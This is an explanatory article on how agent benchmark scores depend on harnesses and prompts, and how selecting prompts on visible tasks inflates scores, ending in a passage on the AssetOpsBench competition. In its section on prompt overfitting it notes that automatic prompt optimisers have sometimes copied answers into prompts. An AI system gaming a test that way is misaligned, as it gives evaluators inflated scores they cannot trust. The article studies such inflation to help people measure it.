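# Prompt engineering and agent benchmarks: how far prompts raise scores, and how to tell such gains from gains in capability

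## What an agent benchmark score measures

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can describe how to repair a program but cannot open the file, run the code or check whether the repair worked. An AI agent is a language model that a control program runs in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a terminal command, and the program carries it out and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model finishes the task or hits a limit. Engineers call everything around the model the harness, or scaffold. It includes the prompt (the developer's instructions, examples and tool descriptions), the tools, the memory, the control code, and the rules for retries and limits. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a grader, usually automatic, and an agent's score is in most cases the share of tasks it completes.

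An agent benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating both. Usage varies, however. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka reserves "agent" for the decision-making loop and "harness" for the software around it, then uses the two words more or less interchangeably. The wider sense of "agent", model plus harness, is practical for reading scores because nobody can run a model on these tasks without some harness.

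SWE-bench Verified, a frequently cited benchmark in this field, consists of 500 coding tasks, each taken from a real issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened tasks from the older SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests to produce this subset.

Merrill and Shaw (2025) announced Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*. It has 89 tasks, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment), a set of tests and a reference solution.

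### One task, from prompt to grade

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns sympy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns a string into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The code used the variable kern before assigning it a value. The report is a few lines long, and OpenAI presents it as an example of a well-posed task.

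The harness first assembles the prompt. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, documents the group's own runs of the benchmark. The prompt in those runs is fairly simple and includes the issue text, details of the repository and available tools, the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) the model may use, and an instruction to leave the tests alone. That instruction matters because the grader uses the project's own tests, so a model that renamed a method while tidying up could produce a sound repair and still fail.

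In a typical run, the loop might start with the model writing a search command to find where the library defines kernS. The harness extracts the command from the model's output, runs it inside a container that holds the sympy code, and appends the result to the conversation. Next the model requests the file, runs the failing input and gets the same error as the user. It edits a line or two, runs the input again and submits once the error is gone. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, documents a setup in which the model submits by printing a fixed marker phrase followed by the patch (the list of changed lines).

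The grader runs tests on the changed code and ignores the conversation. One test, which failed before the official fix, checks in this case that kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") equals 2*x/(x-1). The other tests passed before the fix and should still pass. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, with no partial credit. It has no access to these tests during the run.

In this run the model supplied the diagnosis and the edit, and the prompt supplied the facts of the issue and the warning about tests. The rest of the harness set conditions that are easy to overlook. If the model formats a command wrongly, one harness returns an error and allows another try, while another rejects the action. Some harnesses keep all the earlier output in the conversation, and others cut or summarise it. Epoch AI makes the model submit whatever it has after 2 million fresh tokens or 20 million re-read from a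 cache. It also cuts off the network and deletes the project history from after the issue, because it contains the human fix.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write this down compactly. At step t the model draws its next action from a probability distribution,

a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) ),

where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), s_t for the full state of the run so far, and c for the function by which the harness turns that state into the text the model receives. The model has no access to s_t itself. Two harnesses with different versions of c therefore give the same weights different inputs, and a small difference early on can send the rest of the run down another path.

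Even a very small harness can affect a benchmark score. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a harness whose core loop takes 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, the command line. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's free text, while version 2 uses structured tool calls. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

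### From one task to a score

The pass rate is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted. Agent benchmarks are often small, so a single task can change the pass rate noticeably. In one experiment from *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an unmodified agent solved 21 of 36 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a pass rate of 58.33%. One more solved task would have added 2.8 percentage points.

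An agent will not solve the same tasks every time, because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic distinguishes three measures: pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and attempts are independent, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, while pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Readers can therefore badly misread a score if they don't know which measure it uses. Repeated attempts also average out luck in an estimate of pass@1. The official run command for Terminal-Bench has separate settings for the agent, the model and the number of attempts per task, and the published example uses five attempts.

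Tasks are visible if the developer can see their content or scores while tuning, and hidden if the developer can see neither until tuning has ended. The experiment with 36 tasks split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 visible tasks for development and 53 hidden tasks for the final test, balanced by difficulty, and allowed tuning only on the 36.

A benchmark can hide its tests from the agent without hiding its tasks from developers. SWE-bench Verified conceals its tests from the agent during a run, but OpenAI offers the whole dataset for download, so developers can see all 500 tasks.

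The tasks can also affect a score. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Some relied on outside software that had changed, some allowed too little computing time or memory, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. One, for example, asked for a PostgreSQL query while its tests required Spark SQL. The revision raised the score of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, by 12.1% when running the model Opus 4.6.

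### Three meanings of "saturated"

Some people call a benchmark saturated when scores are close to 100%. Anthropic calls it saturated when an agent passes all the solvable tasks, which may not be all the tasks. In the original SWE-bench, for example, OpenAI found a task whose test required a warning message in exact words that the issue never mentioned. A benchmark with tasks like that has a practical ceiling below 100%.

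Others mean that scores have stopped rising, which can happen for several reasons. One is that only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, in which case a large improvement in a model may raise its score only slightly.

The meaning that matters most for comparing systems is the loss of ranking power. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, make it precise by taking the top five models on a benchmark and comparing the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

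SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n ).

Here n is the number of tasks, which Akhtar and colleagues replace with its square root by default so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the calculation. If the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, the benchmark does not reliably separate the leaders. They call this saturation only if the leaders are also near the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnation otherwise. But they use the best recorded score as the ceiling, so in practice their index measures only how close the leaders' scores are to each other. It seems cleaner to call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably rank the leaders, whatever their scores.

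Terminal-Bench 2.1 reports 83.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5 and 78.9% for its Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code. On the harder version 3.0, which has 74 tasks, the same pair scored 33.8% and 21.1%. With the plain task counts in the formula, the gap of 4.9 points on version 2.1 is about 0.8 standard errors, and the gap of 12.7 points on version 3.0 is about 1.7. Version 3.0 therefore separates the pair roughly twice as well, though by this crude measure still not decisively. The formula ignores repeated attempts and the fact that both agents faced the same tasks, and accounting for both would normally sharpen the comparison. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team applied the same idea to individual tasks and removed two as saturated because every model of the latest generation had solved them five times out of five.

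### Claims about models and claims about systems

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that what a gap between two benchmark scores shows depends on how the models were run. In their example, two models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the gap supports a claim about the models, conditional on that harness. If each ran in a harness that its developers had tuned for it, the gap supports a claim about two complete systems. Zhu and colleagues call the line around the thing under comparison the "candidate boundary". Whatever lies outside it should stay fixed or matched, unless the evaluator varies it over a list declared in advance to test robustness. They draw an analogy with motor racing, where a test bench compares engines but a lap time also depends on the car,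 driver, tyres and strategy, so a faster lap should not be credited to the engine alone.

Zhang and colleagues write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H. A model claim compares two models in the same harness, B(M₁, H) with B(M₂, H), while a system claim compares two models in different harnesses, B(M₁, H₁) with B(M₂, H₂). SWE-bench has a leaderboard for each kind of claim. The full leaderboard accepts anything from a simple loop to systems that make several attempts and review them. The "bash only" leaderboard runs every model in the same minimal harness, which the maintainers say they do not tune for higher scores.

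The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results support comparisons of both systems and models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in its Codex harness and Fable 5 scored 33.8% in Claude Code, which is a comparison of systems because the harnesses differ. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, so that comparison is between models. GLM 5.2 scored 5.1% in Claude Code, but that result calls for some caution because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, putting a different model into a production harness may measure its compatibility with that harness. Some developers also train a model for a particular harness. Raschka mentions, for example, that OpenAI kept a separate Codex variant of GPT-5.3. Zhu and colleagues concede that no reference harness is neutral, so a claim about a model should always name the harness used. Developers often publish scores without naming it. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic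 Benchmaxxing*, complained after a week of major releases that developers had given very little information about harness, prompts or tools.

If only the prompt changes, the gain is B(M, H′) − B(M, H), with the same model M in both terms. The gain can be real for the system, because whoever deploys the agent with the new prompt gets more tasks done. It cannot show that the model has become more capable, since the model has not changed, but it may show that an earlier score understated the model's capability. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness built on document retrieval and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR. Work on prompts and tools that brings out what a model could already do is called elicitation. Comparisons between models become misleading when a developer elicits one model thoroughly, runs its rivals with default prompts, and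 attributes the difference in scores to the models.

The value of a system gain also depends on the resources it requires. A prompt-level gain meets a testable standard for low resource use if it leaves the weights unchanged, takes little human labour and is reported with the extra tokens or attempts it used. The last condition matters because a prompt can raise a pass rate simply by making the agent work longer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and cost side by side for a similar reason. On one of its benchmarks, which tests scientific data analysis, OpenAI's small model o4-mini matched the larger GPT-5's 30% accuracy at about a fifth of the cost.

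Searching for a better prompt also costs money. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 each. A developer who tries 50 prompts on 89 tasks, five times each, makes 22,250 runs, which at that average price would cost about as much as the whole study.

A gain that appears only on the visible tasks does not support even the system claim, because the score is of interest only if it should carry over to other bugs. If a line in the prompt tells the agent to check sympy for variables without a value, the agent may now repair kernS and be no better at anything else. Similarly, a prompt that raises the score on the 36 visible tasks from 21 to 26, almost 14 percentage points, but leaves the score on the 53 hidden tasks unchanged gives no reason to think that the agent has improved at terminal work. A reader of the prompt would easily spot a hint about sympy. But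 a developer who tries many prompts and keeps the top scorer can get a gain that doesn't carry over even without such a hint, because some prompts will have scored well by luck.

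## How choosing the best prompt on visible tasks inflates its score

The size of a lucky gain depends mainly on how many tasks the benchmark has and how many prompts the developer tried. Let p be a prompt's true pass rate: the share of tasks the agent would solve, using that prompt, from an unlimited supply of the same kind. On n tasks drawn at random and attempted once each, the score varies around p with a standard error of

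σ = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

With 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%, the standard deviation of the score (σ) is 5 percentage points, so the score will be off by more than 5 points about a third of the time. With 500 tasks, σ is 2.2 points.

Suppose a developer tries k equally good prompts and reports the best score. Each score is correct on average, but the highest tends to be too high. If the scores vary independently, the highest exceeds p by roughly σ√(2 ln k) on average. This formula shows that the excess grows slowly with k, but it overestimates the excess for small k, where exact values for the normal distribution are better. The table gives both the formula's results and the exact values for 100 tasks and a true pass rate of 50%.

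| Equal prompts tried | Exact multiple of σ | √(2 ln k) | Average lead of the best, independent errors | Average lead of the best, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

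The best of 20 equal prompts therefore looks about 9 points better than it is, an upward bias called the selection effect. Trying 100 prompts instead of 20 adds 3 points to this bias, while using four times as many tasks halves it. On the 36 visible tasks discussed above, σ is about 8 points. A developer who tried 14 equal, independent prompts on them could expect the best to look 14 points better than it is, equivalent to solving 26 tasks instead of 21.

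In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the same model with two similar prompts tends to fail on the same tasks. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, we can split each error into a part that all the prompts share and a part of its own. The shared part changes every score equally, so it doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. The lead comes only from the separate parts, so correlation multiplies it by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 this halves the lead, which gives the last column of the table.

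Real prompts also differ in quality, so some of the top prompt's lead is usually real. Suppose true pass rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points (3² + 4² = 5²), and the best of 20 again leads the average by about 9.3 points. On average, only 9/25 of that lead, or 3.4 points, is real. The developer should still pick that prompt, since no other prompt scored higher, but should expect it to score about 6 points lower on new tasks.

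### Noise between runs and noise between tasks

The standard error above combines two kinds of luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate them by defining, for each task w and prompt a, an average score over repeated runs:

μ(w, a) = E[ Z(w, a, ξ) ],

where Z is the score on one run and ξ stands for everything random about that run. An agent's results vary around μ from run to run, and μ itself varies from task to task, so a different draw of tasks would have given a different score.

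Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of another 50. Run-to-run noise then contributes a standard error of 4 points and the sampling of tasks contributes 3, which combine to give the usual 5 points. Running each task five times cuts the run-to-run error to 1.8 points, but the task-sampling error stays at 3 however many times the same tasks are repeated.

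The two kinds of luck need different retests. If a prompt won because its runs happened to go well, running it again on the same tasks will show this, and experimenters have seen leads from a first screening shrink this way. But a prompt may also win because it suits these particular tasks, perhaps because it mentions a software library that happens to appear in many of them. That lead will remain however often the prompt is rerun on the same tasks, and will disappear only on new ones.

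Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured this inflation on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, using eleven open-weight models and two methods of automatic prompt search. For each model, they shortlisted prompts, scored them all on a separate pool of questions and took the top score. Averaged over models and search budgets, the top score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. The reference value is an average over the shortlist, with weights that barely favour the better prompts, so part of the gap reflects the winning prompt's real quality rather than inflation.

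Another of their baselines gives a cleaner comparison. It repeatedly picks the best prompt on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The ordinary top score is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this baseline in all four combinations of subject and search method. This gap probably overestimates the selection effect slightly, since choosing on only half of the questions sometimes picks a worse prompt. The effect is small beside the 9 points in the table, as expected when prompts are correlated and the pool of questions is larger. In a separate simulation, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the inflation grows with the number of candidates.

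### When each prompt depends on earlier scores

So far the developer has fixed all k prompts before seeing any score. For that case Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, give the standard guarantee:

Pr( some score is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The bound combines Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average falls far from its expected value, with the union bound, which adds up that chance over the k candidate prompts. With 100 tasks and 20 prompts, all the scores lie within 18 points of their expected values with 95% confidence. With 2,000 prompts the margin grows only to 24 points, because it depends on the logarithm of k.

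Developers usually look at a score, change a few lines of the prompt and try again, so the seventh prompt depends on the first six scores and, through them, on the tasks. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, because it assumes that the prompt was chosen independently of the tasks used to score it.

One can repair the argument by counting every prompt that the developer might have written under any possible sequence of scores. If the developer learns only "better" or "not better" after each of 20 attempts, there are about a million such prompts, and the margin widens from 18 points to 30. If the developer sees the exact number of tasks solved each time, the margin grows to about 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee therefore weakens as the developer makes more attempts and as the scores reveal more information.

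Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this leak in competitions where participants submit a list of predicted labels and receive a score. The attacker submits k random lists of zeros and ones, keeps those that scored better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. Each remaining list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. If n labels are used for scoring, the combined list's margin over chance grows like √(k/n), compared with √(ln k/n) for taking the best of k fixed lists. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The combined list scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the rest.

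An analyst can also inflate a score unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, another 10,000 held back for checking (the holdout), and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, built a classifier from 500 of them, and tested it on the same holdout. The classifier scored over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

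### Limiting what the scores reveal

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits what the analyst learns about the holdout. For prompts, the visible tasks would be the training set, and the hidden tasks, kept on a server, would be the holdout. The algorithm compares each candidate's average score on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the simulation with a threshold of 4 points, they obtained a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

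The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them use up budget. But with the constants in the theorem, guaranteeing answers to 20 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence takes over a million hidden tasks, even with a budget of one. For 20 prompts fixed in advance, the inequality above requires 334 tasks. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with much looser settings. Still, a holdout of 100 tasks is too small for a formal guarantee from Thresholdout.

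The Ladder of Blum and Hardt is simpler, and its purpose is narrower. It tracks only the best result so far and does not try to give an accurate score for every submission. It uses error rates, where lower is better, and a fixed step η:

1. Set the published error R₀ to infinity.
2. When submission t arrives, compute its error on the hidden sample.
3. If that error is below Rₜ₋₁ − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make this the new published error Rₜ.
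4. Otherwise keep Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁.
5. Publish Rₜ and wait for the next submission.

Suppose the step η is 5 points and the board shows a pass rate of 50%. A prompt that scores 54% leaves the board unchanged, so its developer cannot tell whether it scored 54% or 30%. A prompt that scores 57% clears the step, and the board shows 55%. The published error rate can fall at most about 1/η times, regardless of the number of submissions, so the board's full history contains little information about the hidden tasks. Blum and Hardt use this to show that, with k submissions and n hidden tasks, the error in the published best score grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses submissions.

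They also give a version without a preset step size, which publishes a new score only if it improves on the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between the two submissions. This is roughly a significance test at the 0.15 level, though they call that interpretation heuristic because the submissions are not independent of the data.

Small benchmarks remain a problem for the Ladder. For 100 tasks, 20 submissions and a step of 10 points, its theorem allows errors of more than 60 points. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting (tuning to the particular test examples) when the sample is small. Participants with several accounts weaken the Ladder further, because the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward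 a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

The ARC Prize, a competition built on abstract puzzles, kept its 100 test tasks private but had reported about 10,000 scores on them by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged that this risked overfitting.

### Reuse has done less harm than the theory allows

These bounds describe the worst case, and two large studies of actual practice found much less inflation. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had been tuning classifiers for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet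 and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

At first sight that looks like the bill for ten years of reuse. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)],

where D and D′ are the populations of images behind the two sets. The first bracket is the effect of having adapted to the old test images, the second reflects a difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is ordinary sampling error, which was about 1 point for the new ImageNet set. If adaptation were to blame, later classifiers, with more tuning behind them, should have lost more. They lost less. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

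The new images were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily workers had matched the images to their labels, and average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. They concede that their method could not detect overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same amount.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of differing populations by examining 120 competitions on Kaggle, which splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. Some competitions drew up to 35,000 submissions, yet public and private scores agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where one would expect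 the most overfitting, the two scores typically differed by less than 1 point.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports an average discrepancy of 5 to 10% between public and private scores on Kaggle, with some much larger cases. In a competition to forecast Walmart's sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 or 1.05 to match the trend in the public period. The trend did not hold in the private period, and those teams fell in the ranking. Because the two periods differed, this is weaker evidence about the effect of reusing a test set than a random split provides.

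Blum and Hardt suggest that so much reuse did so little harm because analysts who check only whether a submission is well above their previous best unknowingly follow the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that the classifiers people build may be too similar for selecting among them to inflate scores much, which is the effect of correlation in the table above. They found little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

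### Whether the same holds for prompts

The most obvious difference is size. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, while Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Of the 34 competitions they scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of the five had a non-random split. The other four had small test sets: one had 90 public examples, two had 100 and 209 private examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The last case may be relevant to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from only 12 projects. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps more to noise and flawed splits than to adaptation, but a developer who picks a prompt by its score on 89 tasks faces the same noise.

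Developers can also overfit a prompt more directly. A Kaggle participant sees only one score per submission and never the test labels, whereas a developer working on visible tasks can read the full record of a failed run and, on a public benchmark, often the tests and the reference solution too. The developer can then write what they learn into the prompt, as with the hint about unassigned variables in sympy. Automatic prompt optimisers, which rewrite a prompt using feedback from tasks, have sometimes copied answers into it.

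Dwork and colleagues' analysis of "description length" shows that a choice based on the data can multiply the probability of a misleading result by at most 2^b, where b is the number of bits needed to write the choice down. Choosing one of eight ready-made prompts takes 3 bits, and the chosen prompt's score on 100 tasks is then within 17 points of its true value with 95% confidence. A free text of 100 words can hold several hundred bits, and the same calculation then guarantees nothing. The answers to 100 yes-or-no questions take only 100 bits, so such a text could contain them all. A long prompt therefore has more room to overfit than a choice among eight, but it need not do so, since most of its content may be sound general advice.

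Agent runs are expensive, so developers usually try far fewer prompts than the thousands of submissions in a Kaggle competition, and prompts for the same model tend to have correlated errors. Both should limit the inflation. The findings from ImageNet and Kaggle therefore seem a fair guide for a developer who compares a few general prompts and keeps only clear improvements. They are a much less reliable guide when someone has repeatedly revised a prompt after reading the failures.

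### Selection that outsiders cannot see

Correcting for selection requires knowing how many variants the developer tried, but a leaderboard shows only the one submitted. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its model Llama 4 on a public comparison platform and released the best. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026), Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand.

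They start from the assumption least favourable to the claim, that all k variants are exactly as good as the rival model. The probability that the best of them still leads by more than m is then

Pr(M > m) = E_G[ 1 − Φ( (m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w) )^k ].

Here M is the lead in units of a score's standard error, ρ_w is the correlation between the variants' scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. G is the chance component of the lead over the rival that all the variants share. It has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b, where ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. For a given G, the k-th power is the probability that every variant's lead stays below m, so one minus that power is the probability that at least one lead exceeds m. The formula averages this probability over G.

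For each assumed correlation, one can find the largest k that keeps this probability at or below 5%. Yang and Chen call the plot of these values against the correlation a sensitivity curve. If the curve is at 17 for a correlation of 0.56, the lead would remain significant after up to 17 hidden attempts, provided every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many variants the developer tried.

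Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks, mostly question-answering ones. They examined 394 claims that a model beats the next model below it from a different provider. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, while a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64. Adjacent models in a crowded table are bound to have close scores, and most of these gaps are too small to support a ranking regardless of what the developers did. The result therefore does not show that the rankings are wrong or that anyone selected unfairly.

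Only three claims passed the uncorrected test. The claims for the first- and third-ranked models were no longer supported after a correction that assumed 27 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56. The second-ranked model's claim fell outside the range where the formula applies, but it survived a Bonferroni correction, a cruder method that makes no assumption about correlation. The top model's lead would still be supported with 27 variants only if their correlation, which outsiders cannot observe, was at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 once Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the other inputs.

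Estimates of that correlation depend on how the questions are weighted and on the unit of sampling. For one family of variants that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks. The leaderboard, however, gives each benchmark equal weight, so the smaller one, with 1,319 questions, accounted for 91% of the variance in the combined score. The correlation of these combined scores, which determine the ranking, was only 0.46. This second correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, instead of single questions, as the unit of sampling. In the earlier example of 20 equal prompts and 100 tasks, a correlation of 0.90 implies a selection effect of 3 points, and one of 0.46 implies almost 7.

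The variants in this audit are versions of a model, but the same arithmetic applies to a set of prompts if the developer fixed the set before seeing any benchmark scores. Much prompt tuning uses benchmark feedback to generate new candidates, which Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover. They suggest that leaderboards either ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set, or confirm the winner on independent data.

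## The AssetOpsBench competition: longer prompts, the same public score

In the AssetOpsBench challenge, about two dozen teams tried to raise the score of one fixed model on a small agent benchmark. Half of the contest was mostly about prompts. The challenge was part of CODS, a data-science conference in India, and ran from 1 September to 13 November 2025, according to ACM IKDD's *CODS 2025 Agentic AI Challenge* (2025).

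The competition's benchmark covers industrial maintenance. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes 141 questions, called scenarios, about four chillers (cooling machines) and two air handling units in a data centre. Four specialised agents look up the facts. One reads sensor data, one links failure types to the sensors that could detect them, one runs forecasting models, and one searches work orders, the records of past maintenance jobs.

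Suppose an engineer asks which failures of Chiller 6 the installed sensors could detect. The planner, which is the language model with a planning prompt, splits the question into steps, assigns an agent to each and states which steps depend on others. It might have the sensor agent list the chiller's sensors, and have the failure agent list the known failures and then match them to the sensors. Control code runs the steps and assembles an answer. A second language model, the judge, compares the result with a written description of what a correct answer should contain.

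### The rules

CODS required every team to use Llama-3-70B and to edit only marked sections of a starter kit. In the planning track, teams could edit the planning prompt, the agent descriptions and some code that tidied the finished plan, so even this track allowed slightly more than prompt changes. In the execution track, the planner stayed fixed, and teams could rewrite the code that carried out the plan.

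Each team could submit up to 50 entries and choose one for the hidden test. If it chose none, the organisers used its best-scoring entry. The leaderboard used 11 public scenarios, whose wording teams never saw. Teams did see a total score, six pass-or-fail verdicts for each scenario and a summary of the kinds of failure, so the public scenarios were visible tasks in the sense used here. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *AssetOpsBench-Live* that the platform withheld full run records to protect industrial data.

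Of 149 registered teams, 24 had a public score above zero and 11 entered the final ranking. The server logged 300 attempts, of which 234 finished.

The hidden test was also less demanding than the one announced. CODS had promised ten new scenarios about other classes of equipment, from outside the original 141. The actual test had 11 scenarios about the same chillers, each a variation on a public one. For example, the task in one public scenario was to summarize a chiller's events in June 2020, and the hidden version covered only the first week of that month. The 11 pairs averaged 0.83 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where identical sentences score 1. The hidden scores are therefore some evidence of how well agents handle rewording and small changes of detail, but very little evidence of how well they transfer to new kinds of machine.

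### The same peak with a prompt twelve times as long

The highest public score in the planning track was 72.73%, and several teams reached it. The starter prompt was short, with instructions to use only the listed agents, write fewer than five steps, and give each step's task, agent, dependencies and expected output. The organisers compared five entries, which the table lists by prompt length.

| Planning entry | Prompt length | Lines of code | Public score | Hidden score |
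|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter template, standing in for an entry whose code was unavailable | 745 | 200 | 72.73% | 54.55% |
| Template with cosmetic edits | 757 | 194 | 72.73% | not available |
| Worked examples, repair of misspelt agent names | 3,440 | 372 | 72.73% | 54.55% |
| Rules against invented content, guidance on tools | 7,033 | 331 | 71.43% | 45.45% |
| Sorting of questions by type, long worked examples | 8,849 | 428 | 72.73% | 63.64% |

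The organisers give no unit for prompt length, but it is probably characters. The longest prompt exceeds the template by 8,104 units, while its file has only 228 more lines than the template's. That is about 36 units per extra line, which is normal for characters and very high for words. If the unit is characters, the longest prompt has perhaps 1,500 words and the template a little over 100. The contest therefore compared a paragraph with a few pages of instructions, and its results don't show the effect of the much longer prompts that some production agents use.

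The evidence that the bare template reached the peak is also slightly indirect. The organisers had no source code for the entry in the first row and used the template's own measurements instead. The evidence for the second row is stronger, because they examined that entry's code and found only cosmetic changes.

They also describe three of the entries as tied at 72.73%, with hidden scores from 45.45% to 63.64%, although the lowest of the three public scores in their own figures is 71.43%. That is five out of seven and can't be a whole number of scenarios out of 11, so the scoring probably left some scenarios out for that entry. The difference is too small to matter, but the score may not cover the same questions as the others.

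A score of 72.73% is 8 scenarios out of 11. The formula from the previous section gives a standard error of about 13 points at this score. The judge adds some error too. When Patel and colleagues checked the grading of 40 tasks with four human experts, agreement on task completion had a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One wrong verdict in the competition changed a team's score by 9.1 points, the difference between 63.64% and 72.73%.

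### Three scenarios that almost nobody solved

A coarse scale explains why teams tied, but not why they tied at eight. The results for individual scenarios do. Three of the 11 public scenarios concerned work orders:

- retrieve the 2017 work order for one piece of equipment;
- summarise a chiller's events for June 2020 by type;
- group a chiller's repair jobs from 2017 to 2019 into bundles that fall within two weeks.

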